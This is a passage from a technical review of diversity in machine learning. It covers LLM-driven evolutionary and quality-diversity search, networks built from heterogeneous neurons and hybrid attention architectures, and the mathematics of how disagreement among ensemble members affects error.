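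With 1,000 evaluations per version, the full system had the highest average quality and the largest archive in most settings. The simpler versions lacked the method for choosing promising items, and the simplest also wrote each reason without seeing earlier ones. But all versions had the same novelty check, so the experiment doesn't show what rewarding novelty contributed. A larger archive also means little if the judge is poor at recognizing novelty. In one of the four domains, children's books, the quality scores came from readers' own ratings.

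### Four different models in Core War

If each language model has its own tendencies, several different models might fill an archive better than one. *DEI* (Donaghy and Rastogi, 2026) tested this in Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors compete inside a simulated computer memory. Each warrior is meant to crash the others and keep running.

They built on Digital Red Queen. In each round, a model alters a warrior from the archive nine times out of ten and otherwise writes one from scratch. The two behaviour descriptors are the share of memory the warrior touches and the product of its length and average lifespan. Fitness measures how well the warrior survives against the current opponents.

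Donaghy and Rastogi compared three set-ups. In one, a single model made 250 calls per round. In another, four copies of a model made 62 calls each. In the third, four different models (GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) also made 62 calls each. In both groups, every member sent its champion to the others at the end of the round, where it became an opponent and could fill an empty cell. Merging the four final archives, with the best warrior kept in each cell, gave these results:

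| Set-up | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four copies of one model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

The important comparison is between the mixed group and the four copies, because both groups share champions and make the same number of calls. The copies covered slightly less than a single model, so running in parallel doesn't explain the mixed group's wider coverage. Most of the mixed group's advantage in QD-score over the copies also comes from filling more cells. Dividing QD-score by coverage suggests that its average warrior was only about 12 per cent fitter than theirs.

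However, the caption to the graph of QD-score over time says that the group of copies kept the highest score through the final round, while the table puts the mixed group well ahead. The main text agrees with the table. Fitness also depends on the opponents, which change between rounds and differ between groups, so a higher score might partly reflect weaker opponents. The coverage result is more reliable because the caption and the table agree on it.

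Wider coverage doesn't necessarily mean stronger warriors. Donaghy and Rastogi also measured the share of a fixed set of human-written warriors that each champion beat or tied with:

| Model | In the mixed group | With three copies of itself | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.850 | 0.825 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.767 | 0.725 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.767 | 0.700 | 0.650 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.700 | 0.538 | 0.650 |

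Every model did best in the mixed group, which is some evidence in favour of mixing. But for somebody who wants one strong warrior, the relevant comparison is between the best member of the mixed group, which scored 0.850 (standard deviation 0.087), and the best group of copies, which scored 0.825 (standard deviation 0.106). Only Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the mixed group, gained clearly more than the spread between runs. Donaghy and Rastogi don't state the number of runs, and one entry has no standard deviation, which suggests it came from a single run.

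The experiment is fairly good evidence that different models write different kinds of warrior, but weak evidence that mixing models produces a better one. Donaghy and Rastogi conclude that model diversity is "the key driver of gain", which seems too strong for a study of one game, though they acknowledge that other domains need testing.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

A simple alternative to all these systems is repeated sampling, which asks the model for a solution many times from scratch and keeps the best. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, gave this method and ShinkaEvolve a budget of 20 dollars each on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. Repeated sampling did as well as ShinkaEvolve or better on four. They also tried sequential sampling, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully,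 regardless of their scores. It did as well as ShinkaEvolve or better on six. All three methods tied on two of the nine problems. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight.

The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per mathematical problem, and results from a single run can be very misleading. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), one evolutionary method ranked last of three on a network-planning task with one run but first with forty runs.

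In a larger study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same group (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared evolutionary search with repeated sampling. They ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs for each combination, and drew 8,000 independent programs per task. A proposal in an evolutionary run used about six times as many tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes) as an independent sample, mostly because the prompt contains earlier programs. Comparing methods at equal numbers of proposals therefore gives evolution about six times the token budget.

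With equal numbers of tokens, the evolutionary methods beat sampling by 5 per cent or less on 11 of the 15 combinations, and sampling was marginally ahead on one. The evolutionary methods led by 23 to 28 per cent on the other three, all of which involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The researchers also found that one method's apparent fivefold advantage over sampling at scheduling transactions came from a program that scheduled only 3 of 300.

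I would not

 read the 12 small margins as ties, though. On circle packing, two of the methods were about 4 per cent ahead, which is a lot on a problem where published records differ by less than a hundredth of one per cent. Oved and colleagues also regard their margins as lower bounds, because sampling had levelled off by the end of the comparison while evolution was still improving.

Evolutionary search did better in other tests. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), GPT-5 proposed ideas for training a small language model, and an evolutionary search overtook repeated sampling at 160 and 240 proposals. In *EvoFlux* (2026), evolutionary search was only slightly ahead, scoring 3.94 against 3.91 with one model and 2.45 against 2.39 with another. The method it was compared with drew at random from candidates that the evolutionary search had produced, so the two were not really independent.

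Even where evolution wins, it may do so because it builds on earlier solutions, which doesn't require a varied archive. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested a method that keeps only the best program so far and has the model edit it repeatedly. With equal numbers of proposals and three runs per method, it beat repeated sampling on circle packing and on an Erdős problem about overlapping functions, and did about the same on a third problem. Its best packing of 26 circles was very slightly better than AlphaEvolve's.

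Beck and colleagues then tested whether ways of keeping variety helped on the Erdős problem. They tried showing the model several good programs, adding the earlier programs least similar to those, and evolving 64 separate subpopulations. None of these helped significantly, and all lowered the average result. This is the most direct evidence here against keeping variety for its own sake. But they chose the Erdős problem because it needs the fewest rounds of improvement, which also makes stepping stones least likely to matter. The *CodeEvolve* ablations, which favour MAP-Elites, used circle packing and a different model.

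The Heilbronn results support the same conclusion. In the tests by Gideoni and colleagues, repeated sampling scored 0.0334 on this problem, ShinkaEvolve 0.0356 and sequential sampling 0.0365. Building on earlier programs clearly helped, but choosing randomly among those that ran worked at least as well as ShinkaEvolve's elaborate selection system. Sequential sampling keeps some variety because it doesn't discard weak programs, but it doesn't measure or reward that variety.

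### Is open-ended novelty essential for superhuman intelligence?

Some researchers think novelty matters far beyond any one search problem. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products are novel if the observer keeps failing to predict what comes next, and learnable if studying earlier ones makes later ones easier to predict. Random noise isn't learnable, because studying it doesn't help the observer predict what comes next. The maze robots that keep stopping at slightly different points would probably fail to qualify as open-ended too, because an observer soon knows what to expect.

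They argue, roughly, that a superhuman intelligence must be able to discover things people don't know, and that training on a fixed collection of human data cannot supply such discoveries indefinitely, so the system has to keep producing new material and learning from it.

The first premise is close to true by definition, at least for superhuman ability in science. The second has held up fairly well since 2024, though perhaps not in a way that helps quality-diversity search. Much of the progress since then has come from larger models and from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever scored well. Reinforcement learning goes beyond a fixed collection of human data because the model learns from its own attempts, but it usually optimizes a fixed score, with no archive and no reward for novelty.

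On the Erdős problem, for example, Beck and colleagues improved their result just by switching to a different model, with the same search method. The best earlier result they cite beat both their result and AlphaEvolve's, and it came from a system that trains a much larger model on its own attempts at the problem. If learning from one's own attempts counts as open-ended, Hughes and colleagues may be right, but their claim gives no special support to archives or rewards for novelty. If it doesn't count, much progress has come without open-endedness, though that wouldn't refute their claim, which is about what superhuman intelligence will eventually need.

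Some evidence suggests that pursuing a score too narrowly harms discovery. When Beck and colleagues trained a model's weights during the circle-packing search, its average score rose but its best score fell. However, they used an evolutionary training method rather than the reinforcement learning behind the recent gains.

Another result gives Hughes and colleagues better support. On a problem about an uncertainty inequality, where lower is better, every method that Gideoni and colleagues tested got stuck at 0.3521. They then reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Gideoni and colleagues describe current systems as open-ended only in a "confined" sense, because people still choose the formulation. A system that could keep finding better formulations would be much closer to what Hughes and colleagues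 have in mind. Whether that ability will come from rewarding novelty or from further ordinary training is an open question.

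## Networks built from unlike neurons and unlike layers

Engineers can also mix different neurons within a layer, or different kinds of layer within a network. Unlike the members of most ensembles, these parts learn together to reduce the same loss, so each can specialise in what the others do badly. The experiments on mixed neurons described below used small networks, but researchers have tested mixed layers in language models with billions of parameters.

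### Neurons that learn their own activation functions

One popular activation function, ReLU, leaves a neuron's summed input unchanged if it is positive and replaces it with zero if it is negative. Other activation functions follow an S-shaped curve or a sine wave. If the function were a straight line, extra layers would be pointless because a single layer could compute the same result.

Choudhary and colleagues let training shape the function instead of picking a standard one. They replaced it with a tiny network of 50 hidden units that takes the sum as its input and returns the neuron's output. Each experiment had two of these learned functions, and in the main one half of the neurons used each. Training ran in nested loops:

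1. The inner loop trains the main network's weights in the ordinary way while the two functions stay fixed.
2. The outer loop changes the functions themselves, in the direction that lowers the inner loop's average loss.
3. The program starts the main network afresh with the new functions and repeats both steps.

Both functions usually began as sine waves, and they soon took on different shapes.

The main task was to recognise digits in a simplified, one-dimensional version of a standard image benchmark, using a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons. The other three tasks were to predict the motion of an oscillator, of a star in a galaxy and of a real pendulum clock that the researchers filmed. On all four tasks, mixed networks did better on average than networks containing only one of the two learned types.

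Choudhary and colleagues show these results as box plots, without giving the averages. NC State's press release, *An ‘Introspective’ AI Finds Diversity Improves Performance*, gives the accuracy on the digits as 70 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for a standard uniform network. It also claims up to ten times the accuracy on problems such as the pendulum and the stars, without specifying the comparison. Some of that gain may not come from mixing neurons. For the stars, Choudhary and colleagues also used a network that learns the system's energy and derives the motion from it, which helped much more than mixing did.

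The networks compared on digits had the same number of neurons and nearly the same number of parameters, since a learned activation function is only a curve that the program can store as 100 points. But the search effort was unequal, because the ReLU network got no outer loop. The networks with a single learned type did benefit from the search, though their function had evolved as one of a pair and might work poorly when every neuron uses it.

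A better control is a network that learns one function for all its neurons. Choudhary and colleagues tested one on the digit task, and the mixture beat it too. But the mixture learned two functions, so a single function with twice as many adjustable parameters might have narrowed the gap.

Choudhary and colleagues also measured how much the neurons duplicate each other's activity. From a table of how the activities vary together, with eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ, they computed the participation ratio:

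R = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Like the Vendi score, R is an effective number. It is 1 if all the variation lies along one dimension, and n if n neurons vary independently and equally. The mixed network had the highest R and the highest accuracy, which fits the idea that unlike neurons are less redundant. However, the networks it was compared with here used ReLU, sine and another standard function, so the higher R could come from learning the functions rather than from having two of them.

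In the earlier paper *Conditional Activation for Diverse Neurons in Heterogeneous Networks*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2018) built one layer from two new types of neuron. The first passes its signal on only when another, randomly chosen neuron in the layer is also active, and the second responds if either is active. On handwritten digits, a network with half of each had an error rate of 1.96 per cent, compared with 2.42 per cent for an all-ReLU network. Each had about 240,000 parameters, and the results are averages over five runs. The mixture also beat an all-ReLU network with 639,000 parameters, which had an error rate of 2.05 per cent. But Lee and colleagues did not test a layer made of only one new type, which would have been the most useful control. Both types use a second signal that a ReLU neuron doesn't have, so the improvement may come from the new neurons themselves rather than from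 mixing them.

### Neurons that run at different speeds

The neurons in a spiking network send brief pulses, much as neurons in a brain do. Each one accumulates its input in a voltage that gradually leaks away, and it fires when the voltage crosses a threshold. Its time constants determine how quickly past input fades, so neurons with longer time constants respond to slower patterns.

Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, varied these time constants in two ways. They either started all neurons with the same values or drew the values at random, and then either froze them or let training adjust them along with the weights. These are the percentages of test cases that the networks classified correctly:

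| Time constants | Digit images | Clothing images | Hand gestures | Spoken digits | Spoken commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, frozen | 97.4 | 80.1 | 76.9 | 71.7 | 49.7 |
| Random, frozen | 97.5 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 73.7 | 53.7 |
| Uniform at first, then learned | 96.6 | 79.7 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 56.6 |
| Random at first, then learned | 97.3 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 81.7 | 60.1 |

The comparison is fairly careful. On the spoken-digit task, varying the time constants added only 0.23 per cent more parameters. Perez-Nieves and colleagues also gave the uniform network the best single time constant they found for that task, so poor tuning does not explain its lower score. Other researchers had scored slightly higher with uniform neurons, 83.2 per cent against the varied network's 82.7 per cent, but they used 1,024 neurons instead of 128, as well as extra training data.

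The gains depend on the task. Speech unfolds in time, and there varied time constants helped a lot. On images of digits, where timing carries little information, they didn't help at all. It also matters which property varies. Perez-Nieves and colleagues tried giving neurons different firing thresholds and different voltages after firing, which made no appreciable difference. In their model, such changes amount to little more than rescaling the voltage, so the neurons looked different on paper but did the same job. (This may not hold for every model. *Neural heterogeneity as a unifying mechanism for efficient learning* cites work in which varied thresholds helped networks to select and transform signals.)

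On spoken digits, most of the improvement came from fitting the time constants to the task. Random time constants added 2 points to the uniform network's score, while learning them from a uniform start added 11. On clothing images, random time constants added nearly 8 points and learning added nothing. Scores from a uniform start varied widely there, by 7.4 points either way, so the random values probably helped mainly by preventing some runs from scoring very badly.

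Random variety also protected against poor tuning. In one test, the researchers chose the settings for speech at normal speed, then trained and tested the network at other speeds. With uniform time constants, accuracy fell as the speed moved further from normal. With a wide spread of time constants, accuracy stayed good at every speed, though it was slightly lower at the best speed. In another test, networks had to reproduce the call of a zebra finch, with settings tuned for 1,000 neurons. Uniform networks made large errors when they were much bigger than that, while networks with widely varied time constants made small errors at every size. Variety that nobody has fitted to the task can therefore be useful when the designer doesn't know in advance what the task will require.

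### What "choosing" diversity shows

In the digit experiment, the researchers fixed the number of neuron types at two and gave each type half of the neurons, so training could change only the shapes of the two types' functions. Training adjusted each function based on its own half of the neurons, so the two would have stayed identical only by coincidence. William Ditto, one of the researchers, says in NC State's press release that "in every instance the AI chose diversity", which overstates how much choice the network had.

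The results also don't show that the difference between neurons itself helped. A network with two adjustable functions can do everything that a network with one can, since both functions can take the same shape. The best pair therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best single function, whatever the task. The mixed networks also did better on new data, which this argument doesn't guarantee, so the added freedom was useful. Showing that the difference helped beyond this freedom would require a comparison with a uniform network that had equally flexible neurons and an equally long search.

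None of these experiments shows whether mixed neurons would help in a modern language model. Choudhary and colleagues found an advantage at every network size they tried, but Lee and colleagues' figures suggest that it may shrink as networks grow. Mixing cut their error rate by 0.60 percentage points with 100 neurons per layer, 0.46 with 200 and 0.26 with 400. Perez-Nieves and colleagues kept their networks small partly because large uniform ones can score close to the maximum on some of these tasks.

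In language models, changing the activation function may not be the best way to improve quality. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) leaves activation functions out of its study because changing them improves quality less than changing the layers does.

### Two kinds of memory

A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Hybrid models replace some of the attention layers with layers that move information using fewer computing resources.

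An attention layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query q with the key k of every token so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Its output is the weighted average of the values v:

Oₜ = Σ softmaxₛ(qₜ·kₛ / √d) vₛ, summed over all positions s up to t

Here d is the length of the lists, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. Since the layer keeps every earlier key and value, it can retrieve a name exactly from thousands of words earlier. But its memory use grows with the length of the text, and the total number of comparisons grows with the square of that length.

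*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) distinguishes two common replacements. Sliding-window attention uses the same formula but looks only at the most recent tokens. Recurrent layers, which include state-space models such as Mamba, compress everything so far into a state of fixed size. One simple version, Lightning Attention, keeps a table S and updates it at each token:

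Sₜ = γSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes old entries fade. If γ is 0.99, an entry keeps 37 per cent of its strength after 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 500. The layer reads from the table by multiplying it by the current query. This recovers a stored value without interference if its key is at right angles to all the others, but when keys are lists of 96 numbers, only 96 can meet that condition. As the layer stores more entries, they interfere with one another more.

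Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Olmo Hybrid* that one attention layer needs 128 mebibytes to store information about roughly 32,000 tokens, even with a common memory-saving technique. A sliding-window layer that covers 4,096 tokens needs 16 mebibytes, and their recurrent layer needs about 1.

Besides efficiency, recurrent layers have an advantage in what Merrill and colleagues call state tracking. For example, to follow a ball hidden under one of five cups as someone shuffles them, you have to apply every swap in order. A recurrent layer can do this if its update rule is rich enough to swap entries in its table. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do it for arbitrarily long sequences, assuming a standard but unproven conjecture in complexity theory.

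Merrill and colleagues prove that some tasks need both attention and recurrent layers. In one such task, a program has a long list and five variables, each holding a position in the list. It swaps the variables many times, then looks up the list entry at the position the first variable now holds. Attention can look up the entry but loses track of the swaps. A recurrent layer can follow the swaps but can't store an arbitrarily long list. A network with both can do the whole task, even if it switches between layer types only once, in either order. When Merrill and colleagues trained small networks on the task, the hybrid stayed accurate as the lists and sequences of swaps grew longer, while both pure networks got worse. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves a related advantage for hybrids without the conjecture that the first proof relies on.

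### Hybrids compared with uniform models

Poli and colleagues began by comparing 21 small architectures on six artificial tasks, such as recalling items from the input, ignoring noise and compressing a sequence into one token. Different layers had different strengths. Mamba did best at compression, for example, and Hyena, a layer that combines earlier tokens through a learned filter, did best at a fuzzy form of recall. Networks that alternated two kinds of block were 8.1 per cent more accurate on average than those that didn't.

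The researchers then trained more than 500 language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They compared them by perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gives to the correct next tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. With the same amount of computation, the best new designs had up to 20 per cent lower perplexity than the best uniform ones, for example 8 instead of 10. Mixing layers may not account for all of this improvement, because the new designs also included layers that activate only some of their parts for each token.

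The best proportion of attention layers was 25 per cent at every level of computation, but Poli and colleagues tested only three mixtures, with one, three or eleven Hyena layers for each attention layer. When they also took memory into account, the best proportion fell to about 10 per cent. On text split into single bytes, even some designs without attention beat the transformer, so the ranking depends on how the data are prepared.

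Merrill and colleagues ran a more recent, larger test. They took Olmo 3, an open language model with 6.8 billion parameters, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that can track state in the version they used. The hybrid had 7.0 billion parameters and trained at about the same speed as the original. It needed 49 per cent fewer tokens to reach the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 35 per cent fewer to reach the same loss on web text.

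The later results are good but more mixed. After a second stage of training, the hybrid scored higher in all five groups of standard tests but slightly lower on two of Olmo 3's four held-out tests. The comparison at this stage is also less well controlled, because the hybrid's batches were twice as large and its final version merged two training runs. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the hybrid scored 85.0 at about 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. Some of that gain came from a new method of adapting the model to long texts. When both models used the old method, the hybrid scored 76.9. At about 4,000 tokens, it scored slightly lower than Olmo 3, with 92.8 compared with 95.8.

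Several companies have built large hybrid models. Merrill and colleagues list Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 among them, and say the largest hybrids have used up to 9 billion active parameters and 36 trillion training tokens.

### Why MiniMax returned to full attention

MiniMax instead stopped mixing attention types. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, alternated Lightning Attention with full attention. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes the successor, M2, which has 229.9 billion parameters and uses full attention in all 62 layers.

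MiniMax chose full attention for M2 mainly because the weaknesses of hybrids were hard to measure. Its earlier hybrid seemed to match full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several pieces of information. MiniMax developed new tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. Still, Sun, who led M2's pre-training, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that nobody knew whether those tests would predict real performance at even larger scale, or whether other weaknesses remained. There were also practical reasons: the software for recurrent layers was less mature, and the layers were more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic and harder to combine with common methods for speeding up a model's answers.

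MiniMax also tried a mixture of full and sliding-window attention for M2. Here are some of the scores before the model learned to follow instructions:

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from English with a grammar in the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |

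The first three rows alone suggest that the mixture was just as good and more efficient. However, these mixed versions came from further training a model that already used full attention. Sun explains that many of the model's long-range patterns form early and that further training can hardly change them. The experiment is thus better evidence against converting a model than against training a mixed one from the start. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that a sliding-window hybrid matched or beat full attention after its developers added a learned way for tokens to attend to nothing. It also reports that too many sliding-window layers, or windows that are too small, can seriously harm performance.

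Sun sees efficient attention purely as a way to save computation and doubts that anyone with unlimited computing power would use it. He also thinks it is unlikely to help a model learn more from each training token, but Merrill and colleagues' result contradicts this, at least for a model with 7 billion parameters. The two teams' evidence is partly compatible because they used different layers. Lightning Attention can't track state in the way that Merrill and colleagues' version of Gated DeltaNet can. Three quarters of Olmo 3's attention layers already used sliding windows, so beating it on long texts doesn't show that a hybrid would beat full attention there. Merrill and colleagues also report better token efficiency than transformers in controlled comparisons, but these were at smaller scale, and MiniMax found its problems only when it scaled up.

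In *Trouble in LA LA Land*, tscholak (2025), writing for a team that builds hybrids, stresses that MiniMax never claimed more efficient attention was a dead end. VentureBeat reports that the company planned a new sparse attention mechanism for M3, its next series.

M2 still contains many unlike parts. Each of its feed-forward layers is a mixture of experts, with 256 small subnetworks, eight of which are active for each token. In a test on smaller models, MiniMax replaced 32 experts, two of them active, with 128 smaller ones, eight of them active, while keeping the training data and the total and active parameters the same. Accuracy on MATH rose from 19.6 to 24.1 per cent, while MMLU barely changed. The experts all have the same design and differ only in what they learn. The change also raised the number of possible combinations per token from 496 to about 1.4 trillion, so the gain may come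 from more flexible combinations rather than greater differences between the experts.

### Complementary functions or variety as such

The theory of hybrid networks describes parts with complementary functions, where each part does something that the task needs and the other part does badly. Attention and recurrent layers fit this description well, since attention looks things up exactly and recurrent layers can keep track of changes. The success of hybrids doesn't show that diversity helps by itself, because two parts can be very different without helping each other.

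The best mixtures are also uneven. If two kinds of layer are treated as completely different, an even split has a Vendi score of 2, while the mixture that did best in Poli and colleagues' comparison, with 25 per cent attention, has a score of only 1.75. More variety therefore isn't always better, even between two useful parts. A defender of variety could still argue that some is better than none, and that the layer that needs less compute should be the more common one.

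Olmo 3 and the hybrid that replaced it both contain two kinds of layer for moving information between tokens, in the same three-to-one ratio. By a simple count they are equally varied, yet the hybrid learned much faster. The two models differ in what most of these layers can do. In Merrill and colleagues' theory, hybrids also differ from one another in this way. Neither attention nor Mamba can track state, so combining them gives a network two kinds of layer but not this ability.

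A control with arbitrary mixtures would test this directly. Researchers could take about six types of layer, choose combinations, proportions and orders at random, and train each resulting network with the same number of parameters and the same computation, memory and tuning effort. They would also train a uniform network of each type. Each mixture should be compared with the best uniform network made from one of its layer types, since beating the average of a good layer and a bad one proves little. Some mixtures should pair layers that differ in design but share a weakness, such as two recurrent layers that are both poor at exact recall.

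Poli and colleagues' study can't serve as this control because all of its hybrids in the small tests included attention, so none combined, say, Mamba with Hyena. The researchers also gave all the architectures without attention the same amount of memory, while attention's memory grows with the input.

If mixtures in the control helped only when one layer supplied an ability that another lacked, the gain would come from combining complementary abilities. If mixtures of layers with the same strengths and weaknesses also beat their best uniform counterparts, that would suggest variety itself helps. Random mixtures might also do well on average only because some of them happen to include an ability the task needs. Variety would then mainly help designers who don't know which abilities matter.

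## When combining different predictors reduces error

The layers of a hybrid network train together, so it is hard to tell how much the differences between them contribute to its performance. Ensembles are easier to analyse because, for some combining rules, a short calculation shows exactly how much disagreement between the predictors affects the ensemble's error.

### Averaging numbers

Suppose the true value is 10, and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. An ensemble that averages the two predictions gives 10.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The difference, 6.25, equals the average squared distance between the models' predictions and the ensemble's, since each model is 2.5 away from the ensemble.

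This is not a coincidence. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1994), derived the general rule, now known as the ambiguity decomposition. Call the truth y, each member's prediction qᵢ and the mean prediction q̄. Each member's error then has two parts:

qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y)

The square of this is (qᵢ − q̄)² + (q̄ − y)² + 2(qᵢ − q̄)(q̄ − y). In the average over all members, the last term disappears, because the members' distances above and below their own mean cancel out. Rearranging what remains gives:

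(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)²

The subtracted term is the members' average spread around the ensemble's prediction. It is never negative, so the ensemble's error is never larger than the average error of its members.

This does not prove that more diversity means less error, although some people take it as proof, according to *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020). If the two models predict 5 and 16 instead, the average error rises to 30.5 and the spread to 30.25, so the ensemble's error is still 0.25. Diversity has grown almost fivefold without reducing the error, because moving two predictions apart by equal amounts always adds the same amount to the average error and the spread.

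An ensemble's error can increase even when its diversity does too. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which the spread more than triples, from 0.04 to 0.14, while the ensemble's squared error grows more than fortyfold. It criticises the political theorist Landemore for writing that one more unit of diversity reduces a group's error by as much as one more unit of average ability. The formula gives the two terms equal weight, but changing a prediction usually changes both, so you can't tell from an increase in diversity alone whether the error rose or fell.

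Diversity helps when models err in opposite directions. If the true value is 10 and both models predict 13, their average squared error is 9, the spread of their predictions is 0, and the ensemble's squared error is 9. If one of them predicts 7 instead, the average squared error is still 9, but the spread is also 9 and the ensemble, which averages the two predictions, is exactly right.

The spread doesn't depend on the true value, so researchers can measure it on cases whose answer nobody knows. Krogh and Vedelsby used it to choose training examples for five small networks learning a simple function. At each step, they supplied the correct output for whichever of 800 random inputs the networks disagreed about most. These networks learned significantly better than networks given random examples. Strong disagreement guarantees that the average member has a large error, but members that agree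 can still be wrong, as the two predictions of 13 show.

### The average member and the best one

*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies the decomposition to teams of AI forecasters and says that an ensemble improves on its average member to the extent that the members disagree. The ensemble can still do worse than its best member, so this guarantee isn't enough for somebody who knows which member is best. If the truth is 10 and two models predict 10 and 14, the ensemble predicts 12. Its squared error is 4, which is better than the models' average of 8 but worse than the first model's 0.

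If two predictors are right on average, with mean squared errors a and b and error correlation r, their equally weighted average has an expected squared error of (a + b + 2r√(ab))/4. If the errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the better predictor as long as the worse one's mean squared error is less than three times as large. With a correlation of 0.7, that limit falls to about 1.36 times. Unequal weights can help, but Krogh and Vedelsby note that the best weight for a predictor may be zero if it is too inaccurate or too similar to the rest.

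Making the members differ can also reduce accuracy. In another of their experiments, each of five networks trained on 160 of 200 examples, with a different 40 left out. The networks differed more, but each had less data to learn from. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network used all 200 examples, and in other set-ups it was sometimes lower and sometimes higher.

### Bias, variance and diversity

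The ambiguity decomposition describes one set of predictions. Wood and colleagues extend it to what a designer can expect over many possible training sets. A model's bias measures how far its typical prediction is from the best possible one, and its variance measures how much its predictions scatter around the typical one as the training data change. Their result is:

expected error = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

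Noise is the part of the outcome that no model could predict, and diversity is the expected spread around the ensemble's prediction.

Suppose every member has the same design, with a bias of 4 and a variance of 9, the members train independently, and there is no noise:

| Members | Average bias | Average variance | Diversity | Ensemble's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 13 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
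| 9 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Very many | 4 | 9 | nearly 9 | just over 4 |

When predictors all share one design, diversity can cancel the variance but can't reduce the bias. Wood and colleagues found this when predicting Californian house prices with decision trees, which work through a series of yes-or-no questions. An ensemble of 30 trees of unlimited depth had an error of 0.30, of which the trees' average bias made up about 0.28, so more trees of the same kind could have reduced the error very little.

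Combining different designs can also reduce bias. If one design typically predicts 3 too high and another 3 too low, their average squared bias is 9, but the ensemble's is 0. This is a good theoretical reason to prefer different architectures to copies of one design with different random seeds. It works only if the designs err in different directions, because if both typically predict 3 too high, the ensemble's squared bias is still 9.

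Wood and colleagues conclude that designers should manage diversity rather than maximise it, because most ways of increasing it also change the bias and variance. On handwritten digits, they compared ensembles of small networks, each with 20 hidden neurons, to ensembles of larger networks, each with 100. The small networks were much more diverse, but the ensembles of larger networks had lower error because their lower bias and variance more than made up for their lower diversity.

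In the same experiments, when only the number of networks in the ensemble changed, diversity accounted for over 99 per cent of the variation in how far the ensemble beat its average member. This was true for each size of network. Adding members doesn't change the average bias or variance, so only diversity can explain the gain. When the ensemble was instead fixed at ten decision trees and their depth varied, diversity accounted for only about 59 per cent. A researcher who varied only the number of members could easily conclude, wrongly, that diversity explains everything.

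The decomposition also holds for many other scores, provided the combining rule matches the score. One common score for probabilities is the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. The matching rule is to average the log odds rather than the probabilities. Forecasts of 70 and 97 per cent then combine to about 90 per cent, and the ensemble's loss is 0.08 lower than the members' average whether or not the event happens. Averaging the probabilities, which gives 83.5 per cent here, also never does worse than the average member, but its advantage is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.55 if it doesn't, so the value of the disagreement depends on the outcome.

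### When answers are either right or wrong

When predictions are scored only as right or wrong, disagreement among models can raise an ensemble's error as well as lower it. Suppose five models vote three to two on a yes-or-no question. If the majority is right, the members' average error is 40 per cent and the ensemble's is zero, so voting removes 40 points. If the majority is wrong, the members' average error is 60 per cent and the ensemble's is 100, so voting adds 40 points. The votes are the same in both cases, and only the correct answer differs. Wood and colleagues discuss these cases as "good" and "bad" diversity. They prove that, under this kind of scoring, the gap between the ensemble's error and its members' average error depends on the correct answers, whichever combining rule is used.

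If three voters are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384.

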